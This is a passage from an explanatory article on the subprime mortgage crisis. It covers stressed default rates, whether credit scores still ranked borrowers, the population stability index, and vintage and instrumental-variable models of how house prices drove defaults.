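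### Every year's loans at the default rates of the crash

Davis and colleagues assembled records of more than 200 million mortgages made from 1990 to 2019, including everything that Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac acquired. Their summary measure is the *stressed default rate*, the share of a year's loans that would have defaulted if the crash had struck shortly after lenders made them. They build it in four steps:

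1. Sort the loans of 2006 and 2007 into 320 cells, using eight bands of credit score, eight of combined loan-to-value ratio and five of debt-to-income ratio.
2. Do this separately for fixed and adjustable rates, full and incomplete documentation, and standard and nonstandard repayment, which gives 2,560 cells. Home purchases and two kinds of refinancing each get their own set, as do the main segments of the market.
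3. Find the share of loans in each cell that ever fell 180 days behind or ended without full repayment.
4. Give every loan from any other year the default rate of its cell, adjust for features such as the length of the loan, and average over the year.

With sₖₜ for the share of year t's loans in cell k, and rₖ for that cell's default rate among the loans of 2006–07, the stressed default rate is

Sₜ = Σₖ sₖₜ rₖ

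Only the shares vary from year to year, so the series measures population drift alone. The default rates differ widely between groups of loans. For fixed-rate purchase loans with full documentation at Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, the rate is 4.2% when the borrower has a credit score of 720 to 769, a loan-to-value ratio of 76% to 80% and a debt-to-income ratio of at most 33%. It is 24.1% when the score is 660 to 689, the loan-to-value ratio is 91% to 95% and the debt-to-income ratio is 44% to 50%.

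| Stressed default rate, all loans | 1994 | 2000 | 2006 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counting all recorded factors | 15.6% | 24.0% | 36.3% |
| Leaving out risky product features | 14.4% | 21.1% | 26.6% |

About two fifths of the rise had already happened by 2000. The yearly path is uneven because many safe borrowers refinance when interest rates fall, which lowers the average risk of new loans. In 2003, borrowers refinanced nearly 35% of the existing stock of mortgages. After adjusting for these waves, Davis and colleagues find that the years 2000 to 2003, which many analysts treat as normal, were about halfway up a steady rise. After 2006 the stressed rate fell sharply and stayed low. In a 2022 revision, they put the rate at 10.4% for loans made in the first three quarters of 2021, counting only Fannie Mae, Freddie Mac and government-insured loans.

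The second row of the table shows the rise in the stressed rate when Davis and colleagues recalculate it as if no loan had risky features, which they define as incomplete documentation, nonstandard repayment and terms longer than 30 years. The rate still rises by 12.2 of the original 20.7 points, so more than half of the increase came from ordinary factors, such as higher loan-to-value and debt-to-income ratios.

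This holds for the whole period from 1994 to 2006 but not for the boom. Ordinary factors account for 80% of the rise up to 2000 but only about 44% of the rise after that. The later figure is probably too low, because many borrowers with incomplete documentation overstated their income, which made their debt-to-income ratios look lower than they were.

Lending also did not shift toward people with poor credit scores during the boom. The share of loans to borrowers with scores below 660, a common academic definition of subprime, grew in the 1990s but was about the same in 2006 as in 2000. People with good scores were also taking on riskier loans, and the stressed default rate rose at roughly the same pace for borrowers above and below 660.

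The basic measure doesn't account for how expensive houses were when the loan was made. In an extension, Davis and colleagues reduce each house's value to reflect a severe but plausible fall in prices, which is larger where local prices are further above their long-run trend. The average combined loan-to-value ratio then exceeds 120% for 2006 loans and reaches 200% for Nevada loans from 2006–07. This adjustment makes some of the price risk a characteristic of the loan when it was made. But the trend uses prices up to 2020, which no lender in 2006 could have known.

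### Why the mix matters more at crash default rates

Two probit models show why the results of the two studies are compatible. Gerardi and colleagues fitted one to the loans of 1999–2004 and the other to those of 2005–06, then applied both to each year's loans.

| Predicted 12-month default rate | At the default rates of 1999–2004 | At the default rates of 2005–06 |
|---|---|---|
| Loans of 2004 | 3.44% | 6.05% |
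| Loans of 2006 | 5.31% | 11.55% |

Demographers call this kind of calculation standardization. Each row applies two sets of default rates to the same loans (*direct standardization*), and each column applies one set of default rates to two mixes of loans (*indirect standardization*).

Moving from the 2004 mix of loans to the 2006 mix adds 1.9 points to the predicted default rate at the earlier default rates and 5.5 points at the later ones. The total increase is 8.1 points, so the mix accounts for either 23% or 68% of it, depending on which factor changes first, as with the invented lender. These percentages are rough because each model pools several years, so neither gives the exact default rates of 2004 or 2006.

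The mix matters more in the right-hand column because the gap in default rates between risky and safe loans widened. A second mortgage is associated with a default rate 1.7 percentage points higher in the early model and 3.9 points higher in the late model.

Davis and colleagues use only crash default rates, cover a longer period, and follow loans for life instead of 12 months, so their figures for the effect of the mix should be larger. They checked their method by building a second set of default tables from the loans of 1998–99. The resulting series had almost the same shape but was much lower.

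Their figures suggest that the crash would have caused many defaults even if lending had been careful. At the default rates of the crash, the 1994 mix of loans would have produced a default rate of 15.6%, and the 2006 mix more than doubled that. Riskier lending added few defaults while house prices were rising and many once they fell. Estimating how many defaults the fall in prices itself caused requires different methods, and neither study tries to measure whether easy lending had helped to push prices up.

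### Borrowers who look the same on paper

Both studies can compare borrowers only on the characteristics in their records, which are incomplete. Davis and colleagues lacked the debt-to-income ratio for half of the loans in private securities and 65% of those that lenders kept. They filled in each missing value with the value from a similar loan. This preserves the known relationships between characteristics, but it cannot recover whatever made the loans with missing data different from the rest.

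They also assume no vintage effects within a cell, meaning that a loan from 1994 would have fared in the crash just as a loan from 2006 with the same recorded characteristics did. As partial support, they show that average credit scores, loan-to-value ratios and debt-to-income ratios within each band hardly moved over the years. This rules out a large drift inside one band, such as average loan-to-value rising from 91% toward 95%, but not a change in borrowers' job security, savings or honesty about income.

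If the borrowers of 2006 were weaker in some such way, the crash default rates would be too high for the borrowers of 1994, whose true stressed rate would be below 15.6%. The quality of lending would then have worsened by more than the series shows. In the work of Gerardi and colleagues, the early default rates would be too low for the borrowers of 2006, and the hidden weakness would appear as a rise in risk among similar borrowers. Both studies would therefore understate how much the borrowers themselves had changed.

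## Credit scores that still ranked borrowers while default rates rose

The average credit score on a subprime loan rose slightly before the crash, yet the share of loans that defaulted within a year doubled. Some observers concluded that credit scores had stopped predicting default. Demyanyk (2008), in *Did credit scores predict the subprime crisis?*, wrote that they did not seem to predict who would default on a subprime mortgage. Fox News reported similar evidence from Fitch, a rating agency: loans that defaulted in their first year had an average score more than 30 points below that of loans in good standing in 2003, but only 10 points below by about 2006.

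The best-known American credit score is the FICO score, which runs from 300 to 850. FICO designs it to rank people by their chance of falling 90 days behind on a debt within two years. A given score does not correspond to a fixed default rate, because FICO aims to rank borrowers well and leaves matching scores to default rates to lenders.

### Default rates at a fixed score

The default rate at a given score rose. VantageScore's *Credit Score Stability in a Changing Risk Environment* (2009) tracks new real estate loans using a rival score, which then ran from 501 to 990. Among people who scored 750 or more, 0.4% fell at least 90 days behind between mid-2003 and mid-2005, compared with 2.4% between mid-2006 and mid-2008.

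Demyanyk's *Your Credit Score Is a Ranking, Not a Score* (Cleveland Fed, 2010) reports that subprime loans made in 2007 to borrowers with scores above 700 did as badly in their first year as loans made in 2005 to borrowers with scores between 500 and 600. Within each year's loans, borrowers with higher scores still fell behind less often. Both findings rest on a chart from Demyanyk's 2008 article, so the same data show that scores still ranked borrowers by risk even though they were a poor guide to the default rate.

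A lender can respond to rising default rates by raising its cutoff score. In an example the Cleveland Fed takes from VantageScore, a lender that accepted scores of 750 and above in 2003 could expect 0.8% of its loans to default. By 2006–08, the same cutoff would have led to a default rate of 1.6%, and the lender would have needed a cutoff of 810 to get back to 0.8%.

Default rates at a fixed score also don't show why risk changed. FICO (2019) attributes such shifts to unemployment, house prices and looser lending, including smaller down payments or higher debt-to-income ratios, none of which appear in a traditional credit file.

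### Comparing borrowers within the same year

Bhardwaj and Sengupta (2015), in *Credit Scoring and Loan Default*, a Kansas City Fed working paper, tested the ranking on more than seven million subprime mortgages made from 2000 to 2006. They wanted a measure that did not depend on the state of the economy, and built it in three steps:

1. Sort each year's loans into groups by credit score, mostly 40 points wide.
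2. Estimate each group's survival probability, the chance that a loan gets through its first two years without falling 90 days behind.
3. Subtract the survival probability of each group from that of the next group up.

If dₜ loans default in month t, out of nₜ that were still outstanding just before, the survival probability is

S = Πₜ (1 − dₜ / nₜ)

and the measure is Q = S(higher group) − S(lower group). Both groups borrowed in the same year, so they faced broadly the same economy and lending climate. Bhardwaj and Sengupta use groups because the three US credit bureaus hold slightly different records, which means that one person can have three slightly different scores.

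Q has a nonparametric and a parametric version. The nonparametric version uses the unadjusted survival probabilities. The parametric version adjusts for differences between the loans, including loan-to-value ratio, documentation, local unemployment and negative equity. For each higher score group, it multiplies the lowest group's default hazard by a ratio from a regression that holds the other factors fixed.

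| Gain in two-year survival, percentage points | Unadjusted, 2000 loans | Unadjusted, 2006 loans | Adjusted, 2000 loans | Adjusted, 2006 loans |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Below 540 to 540–579 | 8.2 | 5.5 | 4.3 | 8.1 |
| 540–579 to 580–619 | 4.5 | 1.7 | 1.9 | 5.3 |
| 580–619 to 620–659 | 3.4 | 2.1 | 2.4 | 4.8 |
| 620–659 to 660–699 | 2.0 | 4.6 | 3.2 | 3.9 |
| 660–699 to 700–739 | 1.4 | 4.1 | 2.3 | 3.0 |
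| 700–739 to 740 and above | 0.9 | 7.8 | 1.5 | 2.7 |

Without adjustment, the ranking seems to have weakened among borrowers with low scores. Moving up one score group from 540–579 raised survival by 4.5 points for loans made in 2000 but by only 1.7 points for loans made in 2006. When scores are split into 20-point groups, 2006 borrowers with scores of 580–599 defaulted slightly more often than those with scores of 560–579. After adjustment, the weakening disappears, and each move up a score group raises survival more for 2006 loans than for 2000 loans. Bhardwaj and Sengupta conclude that the ranking of borrowers by score remained fairly stable.

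### Higher scores on riskier loans

The unadjusted and adjusted results differ because lenders increasingly used good scores to offset other risks. In 2000, a borrower with a combined loan-to-value ratio of 100% had a credit score about 6 points higher than a similar borrower at 80% (0.32 points per percentage point). By 2006, the gap was about 18 points (0.89 per percentage point). Borrowers without full documentation also had higher scores than those with it, by 15 points in 2000 and 20 points in 2006.

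Suppose borrowers with a score of 620 default at 5% if their loan-to-value ratio is 80% and at 10% if it is 95%. When the share with the higher ratio grows from one fifth to three fifths, the default rate at a score of 620 rises from 6% to 8%. The score still measures the same thing, but more of the borrowers at that score have riskier loans. The increase is concept drift if the analyst records only the score, but population drift if the analyst also records the loan-to-value ratio.

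The ranking also appears to weaken. Suppose borrowers with a score of 580 default at 8% and 14% at the same two ratios, and one fifth of them have the higher ratio throughout. Their overall default rate stays at 9.2%, so the gap between the two scores shrinks from 3.2 percentage points to 1.2. Yet the gap between the two scores at each ratio has not changed.

This probably explains much of the narrowing gap that Fitch found. According to National Mortgage News, Fitch still considered credit scores highly predictive among loans with similar characteristics, but less important once a loan carried other risks.

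Some also suspected that scores had become inflated, perhaps because people had learned to raise them without becoming more creditworthy. Bhardwaj and Sengupta compared the loans of 2000–02 with those of 2004–06 and found that the probability of a score above 600 rose by 11.6 percentage points among subprime borrowers but by only about 0.5 points among the public. This rules out general inflation, but not manipulation by the people who took out subprime loans. Widespread manipulation should have made scores predict default less well in the later years, especially at the low end, but the adjusted results show no sign of that.

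### How much separation remained

The adjusted gains make the scores look better than they were, because a difference in percentage points tends to grow when defaults become more common. If two groups' default rates double from 10% and 5% to 20% and 10%, the gap grows from 5 points to 10, although the riskier group is still twice as likely to default. Comparing borrowers within the same year removes the economy's effect only if the economy adds the same number of percentage points to both groups' default rates.

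Bhardwaj and Sengupta also report ratios, which avoid this problem. Holding other factors fixed, borrowers with scores of 660–699 had 0.45 times the default hazard of those below 540 among loans made in 2000. The ratio fell to 0.32 for 2004, so the score separated borrowers better, and returned to 0.45 for 2006. For scores of 740 and above, it fell from 0.29 to 0.19 and then rose to 0.33. These figures support the claim that ranking was fairly stable over the whole period, but not that it improved, since separation got worse between 2004 and 2006.

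VantageScore's figures, which do not adjust for other features of the loans, show a larger loss of separation. Among real estate loans made in 2002–03, prime borrowers had foreclosures, bankruptcies and write-offs at 12% of the subprime rate. For loans made in 2005–06, the figure was 27%. VantageScore still describes its ranking as very strong, because default rates rose steadily from the highest-scoring tenth of borrowers to the lowest. This test is easy to pass because it requires only that the groups stay in order, however close their default rates are.

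FICO reports a better measure, the KS statistic, which many lenders monitor as a warning sign. It was slightly higher in 2019 than in 2009. But the series starts after most of the fall in house prices, and it covers existing accounts of every kind. Both companies also sell scores, so the Kansas City Fed study is more useful evidence on subprime mortgages.

### Mortgages and credit cards at the same score

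In February 2010, FICO announced a finding that seemed to go further. National Mortgage Professional's *FICO analysis finds disturbing trends in consumer credit behavior* (2010) reports that, among people with scores of 760 to 789, 0.3% defaulted on real estate loans in 2009 and 0.1% on credit cards. Mortgages had long been the safer debt, since a borrower who defaults on one can lose the house. Across all scores, cards were still more likely than mortgages to fall 90 days behind, but the ratio had dropped from more than three in 2005 to 1.6 in 2008–09.

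The finding shows that a score of 775 no longer meant what it used to for a lender choosing between the two products. It doesn't show that the score had stopped ranking mortgage borrowers, because it compares two kinds of debt at one score. People with a score of 775 could be riskier on mortgages than on cards and still be safer on both than people with a score of 700.

FICO's chief executive, Mark Greene, said that even low-risk consumers were changing how they valued different kinds of credit, which suggests that people were choosing to pay their cards first. The default rates are not enough to confirm this, because falling house prices alone would raise mortgage defaults relative to card defaults, and because mortgage holders and card holders are not quite the same people.

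### The population stability index

Lenders want a warning before the defaults arrive. Many use the population stability index, or PSI, which compares the mix of recent borrowers with the mix in the data used to build the model. The analyst sorts borrowers into bands, usually by score, and calculates

PSI = Σₖ (sₖ′ − sₖ) × ln(sₖ′ / sₖ)

where sₖ is the share of borrowers in band k when the lender built the model and sₖ′ is the share now. A band that grows makes both factors positive, and a band that shrinks makes both negative, so every change adds to the total.

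For the invented lender whose type A borrowers fell from 80% to 60% of loans while type B rose from 20% to 40%, the calculation is

PSI = (−0.2) × ln(0.6 / 0.8) + 0.2 × ln(0.4 / 0.2) = 0.058 + 0.139 = 0.20

Lenders usually read a PSI below 0.10 as little change, 0.10 to 0.25 as a moderate change, and above 0.25 as a large change that calls for action. Yurdakul (2018) points out in *Statistical Properties of Population Stability Index* that lenders use these thresholds without knowing how often they give false alarms or miss real changes. Small samples produce many false alarms. When nothing has changed, the average PSI is roughly (K − 1)(1/n + 1/m) for K bands and samples of n and m borrowers. With ten bands and 100 borrowers in each sample, that is 0.18. Many credit teams still treat 0.10 as a warning threshold, according to Real World Data Science's *The Hidden Statistics Behind Credit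 Risk* (2026).

The formula contains no default rates, so a lender can calculate the index as soon as applications come in, but the index cannot detect concept drift. *Evidence Sufficiency Under Delayed Ground Truth* (2026) describes the same limitation in monitors that track only changes in P(X).

Suppose the invented lender's mix had stayed at 80% type A and 20% type B while both default rates doubled, from 2% to 4% for type A and from 10% to 20% for type B. The PSI would be zero, and the model would rank borrowers slightly better than before, with the AUC rising from 0.684 to 0.692. But the model would predict a default rate of 3.6%, half the actual rate of 7.2%.

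The PSI can also raise a false alarm. *CredWise* (2026) compares loans from 2018 with those from 2007 to 2016 and finds a PSI of 0.33 for the share of available revolving credit that borrowers were using. As *CredWise* notes, this does not show that the model had got worse. A good model may already account for such a change, and the PSI does not indicate whether borrowers became safer or riskier.

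PSI monitoring would have raised little alarm about subprime lending before the crash. The score distributions that Bhardwaj and Sengupta compare imply a PSI of about 0.07 between loans from 2000–02 and loans from 2004–06, below the first threshold, and the shift was toward higher scores.

A lender could calculate a separate PSI for the loan-to-value ratio, but this can still miss population drift. If the distributions of scores and ratios each stay the same, but the lender begins to give its highest-ratio loans to borrowers with higher scores, both indexes stay at zero while the default rate at each score changes. To detect this, the lender has to define its bands by score and loan-to-value ratio together.

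## Worse loans or falling prices: subprime vintages of 2001 to 2007

A lender that sorted its borrowers by both credit score and loan-to-value ratio would understand its mix of loans better, but it still could not tell whether the loans or the housing market caused its rising defaults. Two studies use the same database of securitized subprime mortgages, from the data company CoreLogic, and reach different answers. *Understanding the Subprime Mortgage Crisis* (Demyanyk and Van Hemert, 2007) concludes that the loans got worse every year in ways that the recorded characteristics do not capture. *An IV Hazard Model of Loan Default* (Palmer, 2023) concludes that falling house prices explain most of the difference between good and bad vintages, and that little unexplained decline in loan quality remains.

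### A regression with a term for each vintage

Demyanyk and Van Hemert fitted their model to a random sample of one million loans made from 2001 to 2007. They followed each loan for up to 17 months, the greatest age they could observe for the 2007 vintage, and noted the first time the borrower fell at least 60 days behind. If P is the chance that this happens in month t of the loan's life, given that it has not happened before, the model is

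log(P / (1 − P)) = αₜ + β·x + Dₖ

The term αₜ has a separate value for each month of loan age. The list x contains the characteristics of the loan and the borrower, and some later events, chiefly the change in local house prices since the loan was made. Dₖ is the coefficient on a *dummy variable*, which equals 1 for loans made in year k and 0 for all others. It measures the vintage effect, which is how much more likely loans made in year k were to fall behind than loans made in 2001 with the same age, characteristics and price change.

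The age terms matter in practice. When Ben Bernanke, then chairman of the Federal Reserve, said in August 2007 that serious delinquencies on fixed-rate subprime loans had been fairly stable, the fixed-rate loans made in 2006 were doing much worse than earlier ones had at the same age. Fixed-rate loans had become less popular, so the outstanding pool was aging, which hid the poor performance of the newest loans.

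The next table shows how much the main factors contributed to the odds of delinquency in each vintage. Values are changes in the log odds, multiplied by 100, so a small value is roughly a percentage change in the odds, while +67 nearly doubles them. The contributions of recorded factors are relative to the average loan, and the vintage effects are relative to 2001.

| Vintage | House prices | Loan's interest rate | Credit score | Combined loan-to-value ratio | All recorded factors | Vintage effect |
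|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2001 | +7 | +40 | +14 | −7 | +52 | 0 |
| 2002 | +5 | +17 | +7 | −6 | +18 | +5 |
| 2003 | −11 | −5 | 0 | −3 | −28 | +24 |
| 2004 | −16 | −13 | −1 | 0 | −34 | +50 |
| 2005 | −2 | −8 | −3 | +2 | −9 | +58 |
| 2006 | +21 | +11 | −1 | +3 | +45 | +65 |
| 2007 | +33 | +14 | +3 | −1 | +56 | +67 |

The vintage effect rises with every vintage from 2001 to 2007, and each increase except the last is statistically significant. The 2001 loans had the third-worst delinquency record of the seven vintages but the best after adjustment, because their borrowers had low credit scores, paid high interest rates and faced rising unemployment. The recorded factors were about as unfavorable in 2001 as in 2007, so they explain almost none of the difference between those two vintages.

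A loan characteristic can predict delinquency well but explain little of the change in delinquency over time if it barely changes itself. Raising the debt-to-income ratio by one standard deviation multiplies the odds of delinquency by 1.14, but the average ratio in 2006 was only 0.2 standard deviations above its earlier level. House prices were the only factor that contributed much to the poor performance of the 2006 and 2007 vintages.

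In the version published in 2011, Demyanyk and Van Hemert conclude that the problems could have been detected long before the crisis but that rapid house-price growth between 2003 and 2005 masked them. The table shows that the vintage effect rose by 50 points between 2001 and 2004, but the recorded factors improved by 86, so actual delinquency fell. To check whether anyone could have seen the decline in loan quality in time, they refitted the model using only data available at the end of 2005. Adjusted delinquency again rose with every vintage from 2001 to 2005.

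### How much depends on the interest rate

The evidence for a six-year decline is weaker than it looks because it relies heavily on the adjustment for interest rates. The model includes a dummy for each vintage, so its interest-rate coefficient comes from comparing borrowers who took out loans in the same year. Among those borrowers, lenders charged higher rates to the ones they considered riskier. But the average rate on new subprime loans fell from 9.7% in 2001 to 7.3% in 2004 largely because market rates fell, and the adjustment treats that drop as if borrowers had become less risky. Gerardi and colleagues' early model has the same problem.

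Adding each year's interest-rate contribution back to its vintage effect roughly adjusts the series to 40, 22, 19, 37, 50, 76 and 80 for 2001 to 2007. The 2001 loans are then worse than those of 2002 and 2003, and quality declines only after 2003. The adjustment is too large, since a high rate also makes the monthly payment harder to afford, and the other coefficients would change if the model were refitted. Still, quality declines after 2003 with or without the adjustment, but it is doubtful that it declined before then.

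Demyanyk and Van Hemert found a similar pattern when they replaced delinquency with foreclosure. The vintage effect rose with each vintage from 2002 onward, but the effect for 2001 was between those for 2002 and 2003.

### Did the market notice?

The model also gives each characteristic the same effect in every year. Demyanyk and Van Hemert tested this assumption for every characteristic and found that it failed most clearly for the combined loan-to-value ratio. A ratio one standard deviation higher added 10 points to the log odds of delinquency for loans made in 2001 and 35 points for those made in 2006. This is concept drift, and a single number per vintage cannot describe it because it affected highly leveraged borrowers most.

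Interest rates suggest that investors partly understood this. On loans with a fixed rate for the first two years, borrowers with a first-mortgage loan-to-value ratio one standard deviation higher paid an extra 0.10 percentage points of interest in early 2001 and about 0.30 points in late 2006. At the same time, the overall gap between subprime and prime rates shrank. Investors therefore seem to have recognized which subprime loans had become relatively riskier, while accepting less compensation for subprime risk in general.

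Kau, Keenan and colleagues (2011), in *Subprime mortgage default*, date the change in borrowers later. They modeled defaults on adjustable-rate subprime loans made between 1997 and 2008, and used the terms of the loans to infer what the market charged for default risk in each quarter. They first detect a deterioration in the borrowers themselves in late 2004, and find that the market noticed it at about the same time. On this account, the market was surprised in 2007 only by how far house prices fell.

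The two dates are closer than they seem. The largest one-year change in Demyanyk and Van Hemert's vintage effects, 26 points, is between loans made in 2003 and 2004.

### Ten years of subprime loans, with prices taken as given

Palmer, an economist at MIT, drew a 1% random sample of subprime first mortgages made from 2003 to 2007 and followed them until April 2013. Of the 32,172 loans, 24% defaulted, 50% were repaid in full and 26% were still outstanding. Palmer dated a default from the month the loan entered foreclosure or the lender took the house, and counted it only if the loan ended without full repayment.

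As in Gerardi and colleagues' data, the loan products changed more than the borrowers did. Second mortgages accompanied 7% of the 2003 loans and 28% of the 2006 loans, and the share of balloon loans, which leave a large payment due at the end, grew from 1% to 21%. Between the same two vintages, the share of loans that defaulted rose from 11% to 36%, and the share that borrowers repaid early fell from 76% to 28%.

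Palmer models the default hazard as

λ(t) = λ₀(t) × exp(γₖ + θ·w + μ·Δp + a)

The baseline λ₀(t) is the hazard at each loan age, and the other terms scale it up or down. The vintage effect γₖ is measured relative to 2003, and w is the set of characteristics recorded when the loan was made. Δp is the change in the logarithm of local house prices over the past 12 months, and a is a constant for each metropolitan area. Fitting the model with different sets of factors shows how much of the gap between vintages each set explains. The vintage effects below are differences in the log hazard, multiplied by 100.

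| Factors in the model, besides loan age | 2004 | 2005 | 2006 | 2007 | Average share of gap explained |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 22 | 72 | 95 | 73 | – |
| Area, loan and borrower traits | 19 | 52 | 58 | 47 | 29% |
| Area and house prices | 14 | 41 | 47 | 24 | 50% |
| All of these | 9 | 19 | 5 | −11 | 85% |

As with the invented lender, the contributions depend on the order. Loan and borrower traits explain 29% of the gap if they enter first and 35% if they enter after prices. Prices explain 50% if they enter first and 56% if they enter after traits. The contribution of traits also includes more than population drift in the strict sense. Palmer notes that a change in products may also stand in for unrecorded changes in the people who chose them.

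The 85% slightly overstates how well the model fits. It is an average over the four vintages, and for 2007 the model predicts more defaults than occurred, given the borrowers' traits and the prices they faced. The average counts this vintage as 115% explained, which offsets the shortfalls in the other three. If a 15-point overshoot counts the same as a 15-point shortfall, the average is 78%.

### Why house prices cannot be taken as given

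These percentages are associations. They would measure the effect of prices on defaults only if nothing else moved both, and loose credit may well have done so.

Suppose lenders in one city start approving weaker borrowers. More people can now bid for houses, so prices rise. Some of the new borrowers later stop paying, the lenders sell their houses, and prices fall. Falling prices and defaults will occur together even if the price falls caused none of the defaults. A regression that takes prices as given will then attribute to the housing market defaults that careless lending caused, and the loans will look better than they were. Foreclosures can also lower the prices of neighboring houses, so causation may run from defaults to prices. Economists call a variable *endogenous* when, like prices here, it is correlated with unmeasured causes of the outcome.

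Measurement error works in the opposite direction, usually making an estimated effect too small. Nobody observes the value of a house between sales, so Palmer uses a price index for the whole metropolitan area, which only approximates the change in value of each borrower's house.

An *instrument* can deal with both problems. It is a variable that predicts house prices and is connected with default only through them. In effect, the analyst uses only the part of the price movement that the instrument predicts.

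### The control-function method, step by step

Cities with large housing booms and busts in the 1980s tended to have them again in the 2000s. Subprime lending was not yet widespread in the 1980s, so it cannot have caused those earlier swings. Palmer builds the instrument from this pattern:

1. For each metropolitan area, calculate σ, the standard deviation of monthly changes in its house-price index from 1980 to 1995.
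2. Regress the 12-month price change on σ, with a separate coefficient for each calendar month, and on the other factors in the default model. In a month when prices were falling nationally, this predicts a larger fall in areas with a history of large swings.
3. Subtract the predicted price change from the actual one. The difference, v, is the part of the price change that the area's history does not predict.
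4. Fit the default model with both the actual price change and v:

λ(t) = λ₀(t) × exp(γₖ + θ·w + μ·Δp + ρ·v + a)

5. Widen the margins of error on the estimates to allow for the fact that v is itself an estimate.

Suppose prices fall 10% in two cities. The regression predicts a fall of 9% in the first, where prices have always swung widely, but only 3% in the second, where they have been more stable. The remaining seven points in the second city suggest a local cause, perhaps a wave of bad loans, that may have raised defaults directly. The coefficient ρ captures the extra default risk associated with such unpredicted price changes, v, so μ measures the effect of prices themselves. The term ρ·v is called the *control function* because it controls for the hidden common cause.

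If ρ were zero, prices could be taken as given after all. Palmer estimates it at about 1.0, significantly different from zero.

### What has to be true of the instrument

The instrument must predict prices, which is easy to check. Past volatility, with its monthly coefficients, accounts for half of the variation in 12-month price changes.

It must also have no link to defaults except through prices. Permanent differences between cities are not a problem, because the model has a constant for each area. The method would fail if careless lending increased more in historically volatile cities than in calm ones in the 2000s, or if the recession was deeper there. Palmer looked for signs of this and found few. The subprime share of new mortgages followed much the same path in volatile and calm areas. During the Great Recession, unemployment was about one percentage point lower in the most volatile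 quarter of areas than in the calmest quarter. Past volatility also did not predict any trend in credit scores, debt-to-income ratios, loan-to-value ratios or the share of borrowers living in the house. These checks are reassuring, but they can't rule out differences in characteristics that were not recorded.

A bigger concern is that the estimate relies on national changes over time as well as differences between cities. Palmer leaves out a separate term for each calendar month because the model is supposed to explain the national rise in defaults. Such terms would also be hard to separate from loan age and vintage. The predicted price series rises and falls in every city at the same time, though by different amounts, so anything else that hit borrowers nationwide while prices were falling may be counted as an effect of prices. Adding local unemployment rates makes little difference to the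 estimates, but these rates would not capture the near-disappearance of subprime refinancing in 2007.

### Four other instruments

Palmer repeated the analysis with instruments from other economists' work.

| Instrument | Why it should predict house prices | Rise in default hazard for a 1% fall in prices |
|---|---|---|
| Price swings from 1980 to 1995 | Some cities are persistently volatile | 4.6% |
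| Sensitivity to regional prices | Some cities follow their region's housing cycle more closely | 4.5% |
| Prices where residents' Facebook friends live, in other states | Beliefs about housing spread between friends | 4.7% |
| Share of land unsuitable for building | Where builders cannot add houses, demand pushes up prices | 5.2% |
| Size of publicly traded companies based nearby | Residents put money into local shares instead of housing | 4.5% |

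The outlier is also the most disputed. The economist Thomas Davidoff has argued that land scarcity is a poor instrument because it is correlated with many things that raise demand for housing. The regional instrument is also flawed because unemployment followed different paths in sensitive and insensitive cities.

If the other instruments agree, the result is less likely to come from a peculiarity of any one of them. Their agreement does less to rule out the effect of a nationwide shock, since all five are used to explain the same national boom and bust.

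### What instrumenting changes

When house prices are treated as exogenous, a 1% fall over the past year is associated with a default hazard about 3.9% higher. The estimate using the main instrument is 4.6%. Palmer summarizes the causal effect as a rise of about 50% in subprime defaults for a 10% fall in prices.

Instrumenting increased the estimated effect of prices. If loose credit had been the main source of bias, the estimate would have fallen. Palmer suggests that measurement error had made the original estimate too low, or that borrowers in cities with historically volatile prices, whose experience shapes the new estimate, react more strongly to price falls.

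| Average share of the vintage gap explained | Prices as given | Prices instrumented |
|---|---|---|
| House prices, without loan and borrower traits | 50% | 58% |
| House prices with loan and borrower traits | 85% | 93% |

Only the right-hand column supports a causal claim about prices, because it uses an instrument for them. It has no instruments for loan and borrower traits, so their coefficients are still associations.

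The rise from 85% to 93% also does not mean that the model fits better across the vintages. The unexplained effects shrink from 9 to 8 points for 2004 and from 19 to 14 for 2005, but the overshoot for 2007 grows from 11 to 20 points and becomes statistically significant. If overshoots count as errors, the model explains 78% of the gap with or without the instrument.

### Exchanging prices between vintages

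The fitted model can estimate how one vintage would have done with another's prices or loans. Palmer calculates the chance of default within five years as

Σₛ h(s) × S(s − 1)

where h(s) is the default hazard in month s and S(s − 1) is the chance that the loan is still outstanding after the month before. Early repayment has its own hazard model, because it too depends on prices.

| Predicted share defaulting within five years | 2003 vintage | 2006 vintage |
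|---|---|---|
| Own traits, own prices | 9.8% | 35.8% |
| Traits of 2003, own prices | 9.0% | 27.1% |
| Traits of 2006, own prices | 12.2% | 34.7% |
| Own traits, prices of 2003 | 9.3% | 17.4% |
| Own traits, prices of 2006 | 21.3% | 33.1% |
| Traits and prices of 2003 | 8.6% | 11.6% |
| Traits and prices of 2006 | 26.7% | 31.3% |

"Traits" are the recorded characteristics of loans and borrowers. "Prices of 2006" are the average price changes that the 2006 vintage faced at each loan age. The exchange replaces individual values with averages, so the rates differ slightly even when a vintage receives its own year's figures.

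The 2003 borrowers would have defaulted more than twice as often if they had faced the same house prices as the 2006 vintage, and the 2006 vintage's default rate would have halved with the prices the 2003 vintage faced. Giving the 2006 vintage the safer traits of 2003 helps much less and leaves its default rate at three times that of the actual 2003 vintage. The riskier traits of 2006 would have added 2.4 points to the 2003 vintage's default rate at its own prices, but 5.4 points at the 2006 vintage's prices. The same interaction between traits and prices makes the mix of loans matter more at crash default rates.

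Palmer's introduction gives the 2003 result as an annual default rate of 17% instead of 8%. The detailed results and the conclusion give only the five-year figures, 21% instead of 10%. An earlier version, *Why Did So Many Subprime Borrowers Default During the Crisis* (Palmer, 2015), defines the annual rate as twelve times the average share of existing loans that default each month. That rate leaves out loans that have already ended, so five annual rates do not add up to the five-year share. Defaults roughly double in both pairs of figures, but the five-year figures are better documented.

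Even with the same traits and house prices, the 2006 vintage has a higher default rate than the 2003 vintage, at 11.6% against 8.6% in one comparison and 31.3% against 26.7% in the other. The gap comes from early repayment, since the unexplained effect for 2006 on the monthly risk of default is close to zero. After accounting for prices and traits, the 2006 borrowers still repaid early at about half the monthly rate of the 2003 borrowers, so more of their loans stayed on the books long enough to default. House prices explain the monthly risk of default much better than they explain the drop in refinancing.

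This also matters for the main estimate, because Palmer assumes that the unrecorded traits that make people default are unrelated to those that make them repay early. If weak borrowers refinanced out of the 2003 vintage, as in the invented example of two vintages, some of the estimated effect of prices would come from a change in the mix of remaining borrowers.

### Credit's own effect on prices, and misreported loans

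An instrument can show that price falls caused defaults without showing what caused the price falls. If subprime lending made house prices rise higher and then fall further, loose credit ultimately caused some of the defaults that Palmer attributes to prices.

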